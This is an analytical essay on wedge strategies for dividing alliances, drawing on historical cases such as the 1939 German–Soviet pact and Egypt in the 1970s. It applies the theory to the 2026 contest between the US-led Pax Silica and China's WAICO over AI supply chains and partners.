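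*The Power to Divide*, Crawford's later book, describes selective accommodation as a bidding war over the target. The target compares what each side offers and how likely each is to deliver. The offer that requires the smallest sacrifice is often an endorsement, such as diplomatic support for the target's side in a dispute. With concessions and compensation, the divider gives up something of secondary importance. Dividers rarely use appeasement, which Crawford defines as sacrificing a primary interest. An offer can persuade the target's leaders directly, or it can strengthen people in the target state who already want to accept it.

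Even a successful offer requires the divider to give something up, and it may make the divider look weak and invite more demands. A state will therefore consider the strategy only if the target matters enough. Crawford calls this the target's strategic weight, and rates it high if the divider's leaders think the target's choice could change their prospects against the main enemy. The target might have a powerful army or sit on an important route. It might also be a country that others would follow, or one whose support the main enemy would need before starting a war. By the same reasoning, the sole supplier of something the main enemy can't replace would have great strategic weight even if its army were small.

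Dividers don't always want the target to change sides, and they have tried for at least four different results:

| What the divider wants the target to do | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change sides | The United States and Egypt, 1970s | Egypt left the Soviet camp and became an American partner |
| Leave the alliance and make peace | Germany and Japan, 1915–16 | Japan stayed in the war against Germany |
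| Stay out of an alliance it has not joined | Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939 | The Soviet Union stayed out for 22 months |
| Remain a member but cooperate less | Russia and Turkey, 2016–19 | Turkey bought Russian air defences and lost its place in an American fighter programme, but stayed in NATO |

### Why a modest request can beat a higher bid

Suppose a target values its alliance at 10. A divider offers it 20 to leave, but the target sees only a 40% chance that the divider will keep its promise. The offer is worth 8, so the target stays. If the target's confidence rises to 60%, the offer is worth 12 and the target leaves. The ally can still prevent this by adding 3 to what it gives the target, which makes staying worth 13.

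Now suppose the divider asks only for neutrality on one issue, and the target would lose 4 by agreeing. Even if the ally takes back the extra 3 in response, the target loses 7 and gains 12, so it accepts. It would accept even at the original 40%, when the offer is worth 8. At 60%, the ally could have prevented a full break by adding more than 2, but to prevent neutrality it has to add more than 8 and be willing to take it all back.

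An ally's neutrality on one issue is worth less to the divider than a broken alliance, but the difference may be small if that issue is the one the divider cares about. Crawford advised dividers to consider whether a less ambitious goal would be more rewarding, according to Lee's (2022) summary of a 2022 event on *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022). The report was published by CNA, a research organisation that serves the US Navy.

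Pressure can make a weak offer succeed, but it often fails because a threatened state needs more protection. In the same example, suppose the divider threatens the target with a loss of 5 if it stays in the alliance. Staying would then be worth only 5, so even the weak offer of 8 would succeed. But if the threat also makes the ally's protection worth 4 more, staying is worth 9, and the target stays, more dependent on its ally than before. A reward doesn't have this side effect, which is the main reason to expect selective accommodation to work better than coercion.

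CNA's analysts also found that rewards generally worked better than pressure. They examined six recent Chinese and Russian attempts to divide the United States from its allies and counted only one as a clear success, Russia's sale of weapons to Turkey. Pressure sometimes drove the target closer to Washington, as it did with Australia. Six cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the analysts chose cases of particular interest to American policymakers.

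### What a divider needs

The divider first needs control over something the target badly wants. Crawford asks whether the divider can offer more than its main enemy can on the target's highest priorities, without anyone else's permission and soon enough to matter. The divider's wealth matters much less. In the 1970s Egypt wanted the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. The Soviet Union could give Egypt weapons but had little influence over Israel. The United States was Israel's main backer, so it could do more than Moscow to help Egypt get the Sinai back.

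The target also has to believe the offer. Once the target has left its alliance, the divider has less reason to keep its promise, and the target has fewer allies to help enforce it. This is another form of Fearon's commitment problem. If the divider delivers the reward first, it takes on the risk instead, because the target may accept the reward and stay in the alliance. Delivering the reward in stages limits what either side can lose. For example, Egypt got parts of the Sinai back under agreements in 1974 and 1975, ended its friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976, and made peace with Israel in 1979. The last Israeli troops left the Sinai in 1982.

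The divider's own allies can block the offer, particularly if it requires concessions from them or if they fear the target more than the main enemy. Israel had to give up the Sinai, and Washington used pressure and large-scale aid to get its agreement. In one of the two cases in Crawford's article, Britain tried to keep Italy away from Germany in the late 1930s but had less success in getting France to cooperate. In April 1938 Britain agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. But Italy also wanted concessions from France, including in Tunisia and Djibouti, and France refused. Italy signed a military alliance with Germany in May 1939.

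Even that was not a complete failure, since Italy stayed out of the war until June 1940, when France was close to defeat. Britain's concessions may have helped a little, but Italy's armed forces were unprepared for a major war, which would have been reason enough to wait.

An alliance's rules can make the divider's task easier. NATO decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Crawford warned that a divider could gain a great deal by winning over even one very weak member. If each of NATO's 32 members had an independent 2% chance of blocking a decision, the chance that at least one would do so would be 48%. In practice, members influence each other, and the others can put heavy pressure on a lone objector or act without it.

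### Germany's success with the Soviet Union

The other case in Crawford's article is the German–Soviet pact of August 1939. Germany was about to invade Poland and wanted to keep the Soviet Union from joining Britain and France. British and French officers were already in Moscow to discuss military cooperation. The Soviets asked whether their troops could cross Poland and Romania to fight Germany, and Poland refused. Britain and France were therefore asking the Soviet Union to risk war without being able to arrange the access it wanted.

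Germany asked only for neutrality and offered much more in return. In a secret part of the pact, it assigned Finland, Estonia, Latvia and eastern Poland to the Soviet sphere of influence and accepted the Soviet claim to Bessarabia, then part of Romania. These territories belonged to other countries, so Germany gave up little at the time by offering them. The offer was also fairly credible, despite the long hostility between the two governments, because the Soviet army could occupy most of the land itself, as it began to do when it entered Poland on 17 September.

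Germany got most of what it wanted. It defeated Poland and then France without having to fight the Soviet Union, which also supplied it with oil and grain. Hitler had hoped the pact might stop Britain and France from declaring war, but it did not. The pact also damaged Germany's relations with Japan, which was fighting Soviet troops on the Mongolian border when the pact was announced. Japan's government resigned within a week. In April 1941 Japan signed its own neutrality pact with the Soviet Union, and it did not join Germany's attack on the Soviet Union two months later. Japan had other reasons to stay out, but Germany had shown that it would make a deal with the Soviet Union without consulting Japan.

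### Germany's failure with Japan

In the First World War, Germany tried to detach Japan from the Entente, the alliance of Britain, France and Russia. Japan looked like a promising target. It had joined the war in August 1914 as Britain's ally, but 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Japan)* (2019) says its leaders saw the war as a chance to expand in China rather than a struggle for survival. Its army had close ties with Germany's. Yamagata Aritomo, an elder statesman who influenced policy from behind the scenes, thought the Entente had only a 60% chance of winning.

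German diplomats approached Japanese envoys in Beijing and Stockholm about a separate peace. Their main offer was to let Japan keep the Chinese port of Qingdao and Germany's islands in the northern Pacific. But Japan had captured all of these by November 1914, and Germany had no forces nearby that could take them back, so it could offer only to recognise Japan's ownership. In January 1916 Japan's prime minister, Okuma Shigenobu, said that Germany had proposed a separate peace to Russia and Japan and that both had immediately refused, according to the Auckland Star's *Germany in the Grip of Finance* (1916). German diplomats tried again that spring. In June 1917 *Intriguing for Peace*, a newspaper report, said that the Germans were offering to give up their lease on the territory around Qingdao for money.

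The Entente could offer Japan more. *A New Russo-Japanese Alliance?* (Berton, 1993) describes its dealings with Japan. In October 1915 Japan joined the Entente's pledge not to make a separate peace, which the Japanese foreign minister expected would give Japan an equal voice at the peace conference. In January 1916 a Russian grand duke arrived in Tokyo with a decoration for Yamagata, and his delegation offered Japan a section of railway in Manchuria in exchange for munitions. Japan's war ministry then agreed to release 120,000 rifles and 60 million rounds of ammunition, on condition that Russia hand over a longer stretch of the line.

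The Entente also dropped demands that Japan disliked. Russia, Britain and France had wanted China to break off relations with Germany, but Japan did not want China to have a say at the peace conference. When Japan's ambassador warned that this demand could prevent an alliance, Russia withdrew it. Russia later gave up a clause that would have limited Japan's freedom to make agreements about China. Russia and Japan signed their alliance on 3 July 1916. Later in the war, Britain, France, Italy and Russia secretly promised to support Japan's claims in Shandong, the province that includes Qingdao, in return for naval help in the Mediterranean. This promise matched the most valuable part of Germany's offer.

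Germany may even have brought Russia and Japan closer together by courting both. Russia's foreign minister worried that Japan would turn to Germany after the war, while Japan's foreign minister worried that Russia would make peace with Germany first, so each wanted a promise from the other. In the published part of their alliance, the two countries agreed not to join any arrangement directed against each other, which Berton sees as a sign of these suspicions. He thinks the alliance made a separate peace between Japan and Germany less likely, but doubts that it brought Russia many more munitions.

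Russia gave up little in the end to bind Japan, because the two countries had not completed the railway transfer when the Russian Revolution ended the alliance. Germany's failure is also easy to explain without much theory. Japan already had what it wanted from Germany, and changing sides would have put it at odds, or even at war, with the British navy. Crawford's framework also explains why Germany would have struggled to offer more, since the Entente controlled nearly everything else that Japan wanted.

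### When a divider has little to offer

States trying to divide an alliance often use coercion, even though rewards tend to work better. The political scientist Izumikawa argued in 2013 that these states usually prefer rewards, but turn to coercion when they feel gravely threatened by the target's close alignment with their main enemy and cannot offer enough to change it. If he is right, comparing success rates makes coercion look less effective than it is, because states use it mainly in the hardest cases.

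Izumikawa's two cases come from early Cold War American policy toward the alliance between China and the Soviet Union. At first the United States hoped to keep the two apart by showing restraint. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not give military aid to the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, which China's new communist government wanted to capture. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, accused the Soviet Union of trying to take over parts of northern China. But the Nationalists had strong supporters in Congress, so Truman could not offer the communist government much more.

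Stalin offered China a military alliance, $300 million in credit, and the return of a railway and a naval base in Manchuria. The two governments signed the treaty in February. China then fought the United States in Korea, which made it even harder for the Americans to make an offer of their own.

The Eisenhower administration preferred to pressure China. It kept a stricter trade embargo on China than on the Soviet Union and signed a defence treaty with the Nationalists. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, argued in 1953 that pressure would strain the alliance more than friendliness would. He reasoned that an isolated China would have to ask Moscow for more help, and Moscow would eventually tire of giving it.

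A coercive wedge of this kind works by making the target a burden to its ally, whereas selective accommodation makes the ally less attractive to the target. But coercion can easily bring the two allies closer first. Soviet aid to China grew in the mid-1950s and came to include help with nuclear weapons. In 1958 Mao shelled Nationalist-held islands, alarming Soviet leaders, who did not want to fight a nuclear war over them. The Soviet Union stopped its nuclear help in 1959 and withdrew its technical experts from China in 1960. The alliance came under the kind of strain Dulles had predicted, but only after China had received much of the help Washington had wanted to prevent.

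Andrew Taffer, a CNA analyst, thinks the United States divided the alliance by applying pressure first and offering accommodation later, according to Lee. This combination fits neither theory very well. Yin (2023) objects in *China's Wedge Strategies* that both Crawford and Izumikawa leave out mixed strategies, although China often uses coercion and accommodation on the same target. A divider might offer a trade deal for cooperation and threaten a boycott for refusal, which widens the gap between the two choices more cheaply than either would alone. But the target may trust the offer less when it comes with a threat.

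Yin also objects that Izumikawa gives no specific standard for measuring reward power. This is a serious problem because a researcher who sees a state use coercion can always conclude that it lacked reward power, so nothing could prove the theory wrong. The researcher would need to measure reward power before looking at what the divider did, for example by asking who held the territory the target wanted or whose market it depended on. In 1950, that measure would have favoured Moscow on almost everything except trade.

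### How an ally holds on to the target

The main enemy can respond by binding the target more closely, through rewards or pressure. *Accommodation or Coercion*, a dissertation on how great powers choose between these methods, treats binding and wedging as a pair because both strategies can use either one. An alliance may therefore look stable because strong efforts to bind and divide it cancel out.

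In 1956, the Soviet Union wanted better relations with Japan and was willing to return two small island groups it had occupied in 1945. Japan's foreign minister was inclined to accept and give up Japan's claim to two larger islands. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him that if Japan recognised Soviet ownership of the larger islands, the United States might claim permanent control of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the war. Japan and the Soviet Union restored diplomatic relations that October but never agreed on who owned the islands.

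*Wedge strategies in Russia-Japan relations* argues that a wedge can succeed without breaking an alliance or making the target change sides. By that standard the Soviet Union had some success, since Japan became somewhat more independent of Washington. But in 1960, after Japan signed a revised security treaty with the United States, Moscow added the condition that all foreign troops leave Japan before it would return the islands. This turned a reward into a penalty and gave Japan less reason to believe later offers.

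A state that depends on an ally for protection can be hard to draw away, even if the ally does nothing to keep it. Between 1955 and 1965, China tried offers and pressure on Japan and Taiwan, but both relied on the United States for protection and neither distanced itself much from it. Pakistan was easier to influence because it had joined the American alliance system largely to get help against India, and the United States also armed India after India's 1962 war with China. China settled its border with Pakistan in 1963 and supported it against India. Pakistan stayed in its American alliances but became much less useful against China. It also declined to renew the lease on an American listening post near Peshawar, and the lease ran out in 1969.

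Binding also has drawbacks. An ally rewarded for its loyalty may let the divider keep courting it so that it can ask for more, as Japan did when it raised its price for rifles. Other allies may then want the same treatment. Pressure takes fewer resources but can make the target resent the alliance, so a leader that threatens a wavering partner may help the divider. The CNA analysts recommend strengthening ties before a divider makes an offer, partly through institutional links that can survive a change of government. They also want Washington to look for areas where China or Russia could offer an ally more than the United States can.

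### Dividing a society from within

Wigell (2019), in *Hybrid interference as a wedge strategy*, extends the theory to divisions inside a country, particularly a democracy. The dividing state tries to influence parties, businesses or social groups rather than negotiating with the government. Wigell describes three methods: clandestine diplomacy, which includes secret support for radical parties and protest movements; geoeconomics, which uses trade and investment to give influential people a stake in good relations; and disinformation. Open societies are vulnerable because the freedoms that let citizens organise, publish and do business also give a foreign government ways to interfere.

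Coercion usually gives people a foreign threat to unite against, and secrecy is meant to avoid this by hiding the threat. But secrecy also makes discovery damaging for the divider, because the groups it supported may lose public trust and the target government may move closer to its allies.

Germany's dealings with Russia in the First World War are an early example. According to 1914-1918-online's *Peace Initiatives*, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped that if the Allies refused his peace offer, opposition to the war would grow in France and Russia, which could help Germany persuade one of them to make a separate peace. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin and other Russian revolutionaries cross its territory by train on their way home from Switzerland. Lenin's party took power that November and signed a separate peace in March 1918, which split the Entente after years of failed German offers to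 Russia's government. But the tsar had fallen before Lenin arrived, mostly because of the war and shortages in Russia, and Germany then faced a revolutionary government that wanted to overthrow the German one.

Wigell's extension covers more cases but is less precise. An ally's government can accept an offer and change its policy the same week, but nobody can accept an offer on behalf of a divided society. Political conflict may paralyse a government without making it leave an alliance. It is also hard to tell interference from ordinary lobbying, or to know how much of a country's polarisation came from abroad. The theory is most useful where a group, such as an industry that depends on exports to the divider, has enough influence to change one decision.

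### Whether the divider caused the split

The main objection to wedge theory is that alliances may break up for their own reasons, and the state trying to divide them then takes the credit. The strongest case for this objection is the Sino-Soviet split. The two governments disagreed about communist doctrine, who should lead the communist world, and their long border. Soviet and Chinese troops fought there in March 1969, almost three years before President Nixon visited Beijing. American accommodation could exploit the split but could not have started it. Earlier American pressure may have contributed, though Mao and Khrushchev might have quarrelled just as badly without it.

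Egypt had also begun to distance itself from the Soviet Union before the United States offered it a way to recover the Sinai. President Sadat sent home thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, partly because Moscow would not give him all the weapons he wanted. The later American offer gave Egypt a reason to become a partner of the United States instead of a neutral country.

States that try to divide alliances also choose their targets, which can make the strategy look more effective than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 alliance members, 20 are unhappy and each has a 50% chance of leaving without an offer, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. If they make offers only to the unhappy members and 12 leave, the success rate is 60%, compared with a 5% departure rate among the rest. But about 10 of those 12 would have left anyway, so the offers caused only about two departures.

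The bias can be in the opposite direction if frightened states use coercion on the most firmly allied targets, as Izumikawa thinks. Binding can also hide a wedge strategy's effects. If a divider's offer forces the main enemy to spend heavily to keep an ally, the divider has achieved something even though the alliance looks unchanged.

Better evidence comes from tracing how the target reached its decision. A wedge strategy probably made a difference if the target was still considering both sides' offers shortly before it chose, asked for something only the dividing state could provide, and cited that reward in its private discussions. The Soviet decision to sign a pact with Germany in 1939 fits the first two conditions. Stalin was negotiating with both sides in August and got territory that Britain and France could not offer. He distrusted Britain and France, so he might have stayed neutral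 even without the pact. But he would have had no agreed claim to eastern Poland or the Baltic states, and Germany would have been less sure of his neutrality.

Crawford accepts that alliances can split in several ways, not only through selective accommodation, and that a full explanation may need to include outside events, domestic politics or the main enemy's reactions. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can usually find some condition that accounts for the outcome after the fact. His questions about strategic weight, reward power and the divider's own allies provide a stricter test if researchers answer them before the target chooses, which is still possible in the rivalry over the United States' AI partners.

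## The contest over the United States' AI partners

The countries that supply and support American AI disagree with Washington over sales to China, regulation, and how far they can rely on American technology. China played no part in starting most of these disagreements, but it can try to exploit them. The United States wants to keep the same countries out of a new Chinese-led organisation, so some governments now receive offers and demands from both sides.

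### Where the partners' interests differ

Companies that make chipmaking machines earn much of their revenue in China. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024, because Chinese factories rushed to buy older machines that the export controls still allowed. Tokyo Electron made more than 40% of its sales there in the year to March 2024. These companies lose orders with every further restriction that Washington asks the Dutch or Japanese government to adopt, and Chinese toolmakers will eventually win some of those orders.

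Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips in China, in factories that need American permission to bring in new equipment. In August 2025 Washington withdrew their standing permission, and later replaced it with one-year approvals. The AI boom has made lost Chinese sales easier to bear. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026, so it would lose little by turning away a Chinese customer.

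The Dutch government has already had trouble with both the United States and China. In September 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. American officials had earlier warned that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US restrictions, although the Dutch said they acted because of how he ran the company. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's main packaging plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. In November the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control.

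Europeans also differ from Washington over regulation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on developers, while the Trump administration wants its partners to regulate lightly. Many European governments would like to depend less on American cloud companies. Trump gave them another reason in January 2026, when he threatened eight European countries with tariffs to make Denmark give up Greenland. He dropped the threat within days. Six of the eight now belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

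The Gulf monarchies want to host large data centres and own part of the AI industry, but they need American chips to do so, which gives Washington strong leverage over them. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. But the Gulf has not given up Chinese AI altogether. The news site Semafor mentions Saudi Arabia's state oil company among the institutions that seem comfortable building on Chinese models.

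Poorer countries mostly want AI they can afford. According to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, leading Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than their top American equivalents. In August 2026, Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said his country wanted access to both American chips and models, which he called the most advanced, and Chinese models, which he called much cheaper (Eurasianet, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026).

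### What the United States offers and asks for

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. Both have since joined. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission had joined by the group's June 2026 summit, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories in August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan as part of the group and reports criticism that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

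Members agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure, but the declaration isn't binding. They can join shared investment projects, though these have little public money so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million and doubts about how Washington would finance it. The fund would equal about 0.1% of what Amazon alone has committed to infrastructure this year.

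At the June summit, 35 governments also signed the AI Opportunity Statement (formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*), which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The signatories express a shared wish to promote innovation and trusted partnerships. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Governments that sign it take a position but accept no enforceable obligation.

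On 15 November a smaller group of ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They declared that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and planned five working groups. The text mentions "hostile actors" but not China.

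The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, home to ASML, Zeiss and TSMC respectively, did not sign the declaration. They may have declined, or Washington may not have asked them.

### What China offers and asks for

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories. Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia also signed. Nine more countries joined within about a month, bringing the total to 38, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among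 the original signatories.

WAICO asks very little of its members. According to Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, any sovereign state can join, and the organisation had no budget mechanism, clear list of projects or binding standards when it began. It has since started work. China ratified the agreement in November, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Members have held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran called for affordable access to AI models and computing power (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

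| Framework | Membership | What members take on |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 7 in December 2025, about 26 by late November 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 in June 2026 | Shared principles, including light regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 members of Pax Silica, November 2026 | A shared commitment to protect technology and infrastructure, with working groups to follow |
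| WAICO | 29 in July 2026, 38 by August | Cooperation on training, technology and governance, with no binding standards at the start |

*When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026), a sympathetic account of WAICO's appeal, argues that wealthy democracies built their AI institutions around the safety of advanced systems, while developing countries must first find the means to build or run any system at all. A 2024 United Nations report cited by Daily Sabah found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. For many of these governments, WAICO is the first such body to seek their membership.

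China's specific promises are modest. According to Global Times, it will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. Even if every training place went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get an average of about 27 a year.

The models are a bigger attraction. Semafor calls China's approach "token diplomacy", after tokens, the small units of text that companies use to measure and sell the use of a model. China used to court developing countries mainly with ports, railways and telecom networks, and now it can offer AI as well. In July, Chinese officials and executives pitched open-weight models to ministers from countries including Pakistan and Zambia at a UN conference in Geneva. The heads of the leading American AI laboratories did not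 attend.

Giving another country a copy of an open-weight model costs the developer nothing. But it limits what China can ask for in return, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever position it takes on Taiwan. China would have more leverage if it also supplied the computing power or could withhold newer models. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, but such limits would weaken its claim to be the more reliable supplier.

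Governments also care about more than price. Semafor's reporter found many officials in Geneva wary of Chinese models, partly because developers don't disclose the training data and partly because the models can repeat Beijing's views on sensitive subjects. Users with the skills can modify an open-weight model to remove some of this bias. Tanzania, whose fibre network Chinese companies built, is planning a national system that local startups can build on with either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants on an IBM machine. Chan thinks Beijing's AI diplomacy is symbolically important but doesn't have much substance yet.

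### The letter telling partners to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

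Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both the American and Chinese initiatives. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan does not make the core technology it needs, so it wants access to both suppliers and a say in the rules. China is also a neighbour and one of its main trading partners. For the United States, Kazakhstan is a possible source of minerals that now come mostly from China. A Kazakh company said in 2025 that it planned to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, three-quarters of what American manufacturers use.

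Reuters could not establish when the State Department meant to send the letter, and there has been no public report that the department has sent it. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* also described it as unsent. Four days after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed to develop an AI research platform with its Chinese counterpart.

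Washington has not publicly punished Kazakhstan for this. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later met the Kazakh foreign minister in Samarkand and reaffirmed that the United States was interested in expanding cooperation on digital infrastructure, energy and natural resources, according to Qazinform's *Foreign media on Kazakhstan*. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups in late November, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

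The threat was weak because Kazakhstan would lose only its place in a non-binding group with little money, while the United States would lose a mineral supplier it had recruited. The threat would be stronger if Washington made access to chips depend on leaving WAICO, but Washington would then be asking countries to give up more, and some might choose China.

The leak may still have discouraged others from joining both groups. WAICO had 38 members in mid-August and China gave the same number in November, but China was counting founding members, a category that may have closed. The small overlap between the groups is also hard to interpret. If countries had joined at random, four or five would probably belong to both, but most had picked a side before anyone outside the US government knew about the letter, following alignments much older than either group.

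### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend non-US nationals' access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to AI Central. The department cited national security, and the restriction lasted about 18 days. It applied to people from allied countries just as it did to other foreign nationals. Semafor reports that it caused "massive disruptions" for foreign companies and governments that used the models, but gives no figures.

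The order did not break up the coalition. The Pax Silica summit took place on 25 June, while the order was still in force, and 35 governments signed a statement about trusted partnership in AI. Most had probably agreed to come before the order was issued, so their signatures don't show that they were unconcerned, but any concern evidently wasn't enough to keep them away.

AI Central links the order to a shift toward Chinese models. It reports that before February, Chinese models handled about 11% of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. That share then rose to over 30% in a typical week, with a peak of 46%. Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the restriction and expected to save millions of dollars.

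This is poor evidence that the order drove foreign partners to China. The figures cover American companies. The order was aimed at foreigners, though it could also have affected American companies with foreign employees. The comparison starts at least four months before the order, so some or all of the increase may have happened before it, as better and cheaper Chinese models appeared. It also measures text rather than spending. If Chinese models cost 80% less, a 30% share of text is only about 8% of spending, and even the peak would be about 15%. A better test would compare which models foreign customers used in the weeks before, during and after the restriction.

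A foreign government would be more likely to arrange a backup than to switch completely. Suppose an agency gets benefits worth 100 a year from an American model and would get 80 from a Chinese one on its own computers. Suddenly losing access to the American model for a few weeks would cause a loss of 60. Switching makes sense only if the agency thinks the chance of such a cut-off in any year is above one in three. But if paying 5 a year to keep the Chinese model ready would reduce the loss from 60 to 10, the backup is worthwhile once the chance is above 10%. If the June order raised the agency's estimate from 2% to 20%, the agency would keep the American model and install the Chinese one as a backup.

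Countries hedging in this way would stay in the coalition, but the next American restriction would do less harm abroad and so give Washington less influence. A supplier that uses a choke point weakens it in the same way, as buyers find alternatives.

A leading power can therefore weaken its own coalition without a rival's help. The June order gave foreign governments a practical reason to want alternatives, and the Greenland tariffs gave Europeans a political reason as well. Washington has also imposed restrictions on its closest partners while asking for their cooperation. On the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department released the rule requiring licences for advanced chips going there. Within days, Singapore's prime minister met Chinese leaders and spoke of cooperating on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, while Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with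 China on AI safety, according to The Standard. Both countries have dealt with China for years, so they might have taken these steps without the new rule.

But no country is known to have left Pax Silica, which gained members during and after the June restriction. Partners can resent American behaviour and still see no better source of chips, investment or military protection.

### The Chinese account

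Beijing says China offers cooperation while Washington forces countries to take sides. After the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).

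Much of this account is accurate. WAICO accepts any sovereign state, and in November China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The only known proposal to make membership in WAICO and Pax Silica incompatible came from the State Department. The groups also don't have to conflict, since Pax Silica mainly concerns minerals, chips and energy, while WAICO mainly concerns training and rules.

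The State Department says publicly that Pax Silica "is not about isolating others", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. This statement is hard to reconcile with the draft letter, or with Reuters' report that American officials hope to starve China of resources for its AI.

China can leave WAICO's membership open because it gains even from partial loyalty. A country that joins WAICO while staying in Pax Silica moves slightly toward China, whereas Washington gains nothing from the same combination. China's July position paper to the UN on "digital sovereignty", which Stanciuc describes as WAICO's doctrine, fits this interest because it asserts every country's right to choose its own technology.

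China is also less open where it has an advantage. It requires licences for rare earth exports, keeps most foreign chatbots out of its own market, and in 2025 discouraged its companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. A State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese partnerships tend to leave partners dependent on Chinese infrastructure and technical standards. WAICO is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen to its members.

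### Disputes among American companies

American companies are divided over Chinese AI too. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Little Tech Association sent the White House a letter from 179 startups that wanted to keep using Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an open letter defending open-weight AI. Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity had also signed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter restrictions because he thought Chinese models could give China military superiority or help people carry out biological and cyber attacks.

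Commercial interests are enough to explain most of this. Startups save money by using cheap models, Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them, and Anthropic sells competing models. Amodei's concern about security may be sincere and still coincide with his company's interests.

Huang's case comes closest to foreign exploitation. He left Nvidia on 12 November amid the reports of Chinese spying, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The board described him as the target of a foreign intelligence effort but said, after consulting senior US officials, that his return posed no national security risk (Tatlow, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Western Standard, *Nvidia unanimously brings back Jensen Huang as CEO*). Beijing denies the spying allegations. Even if they are true,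 they concern attempts to gather information and obtain chips, and do not suggest that anyone told Huang what to say about open-weight models. He had also argued for years that Nvidia should be allowed to sell more chips to China.

There is no public evidence that China started or secretly directed any of these disputes, either among American companies or between Washington and its partners, but it has openly tried to benefit from them. For example, a few weeks after the restriction on Anthropic's models and the day after the WAICO signing, Xi warned against placing one country's security over that of others. This is ordinary diplomacy, but it can still work as a wedge strategy because selective accommodation doesn't have to be secret.

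### What China would need to split the coalition

China has had the most success with poorer countries, which matter least to the American lead in AI. It can offer them the cheap AI and training they want without anyone's permission. But these countries make no advanced chips, and few host large data centres. If they choose Chinese models, American companies will lose some future sales and China will gain influence over technical standards, but neither would soon reduce the United States' computing power.

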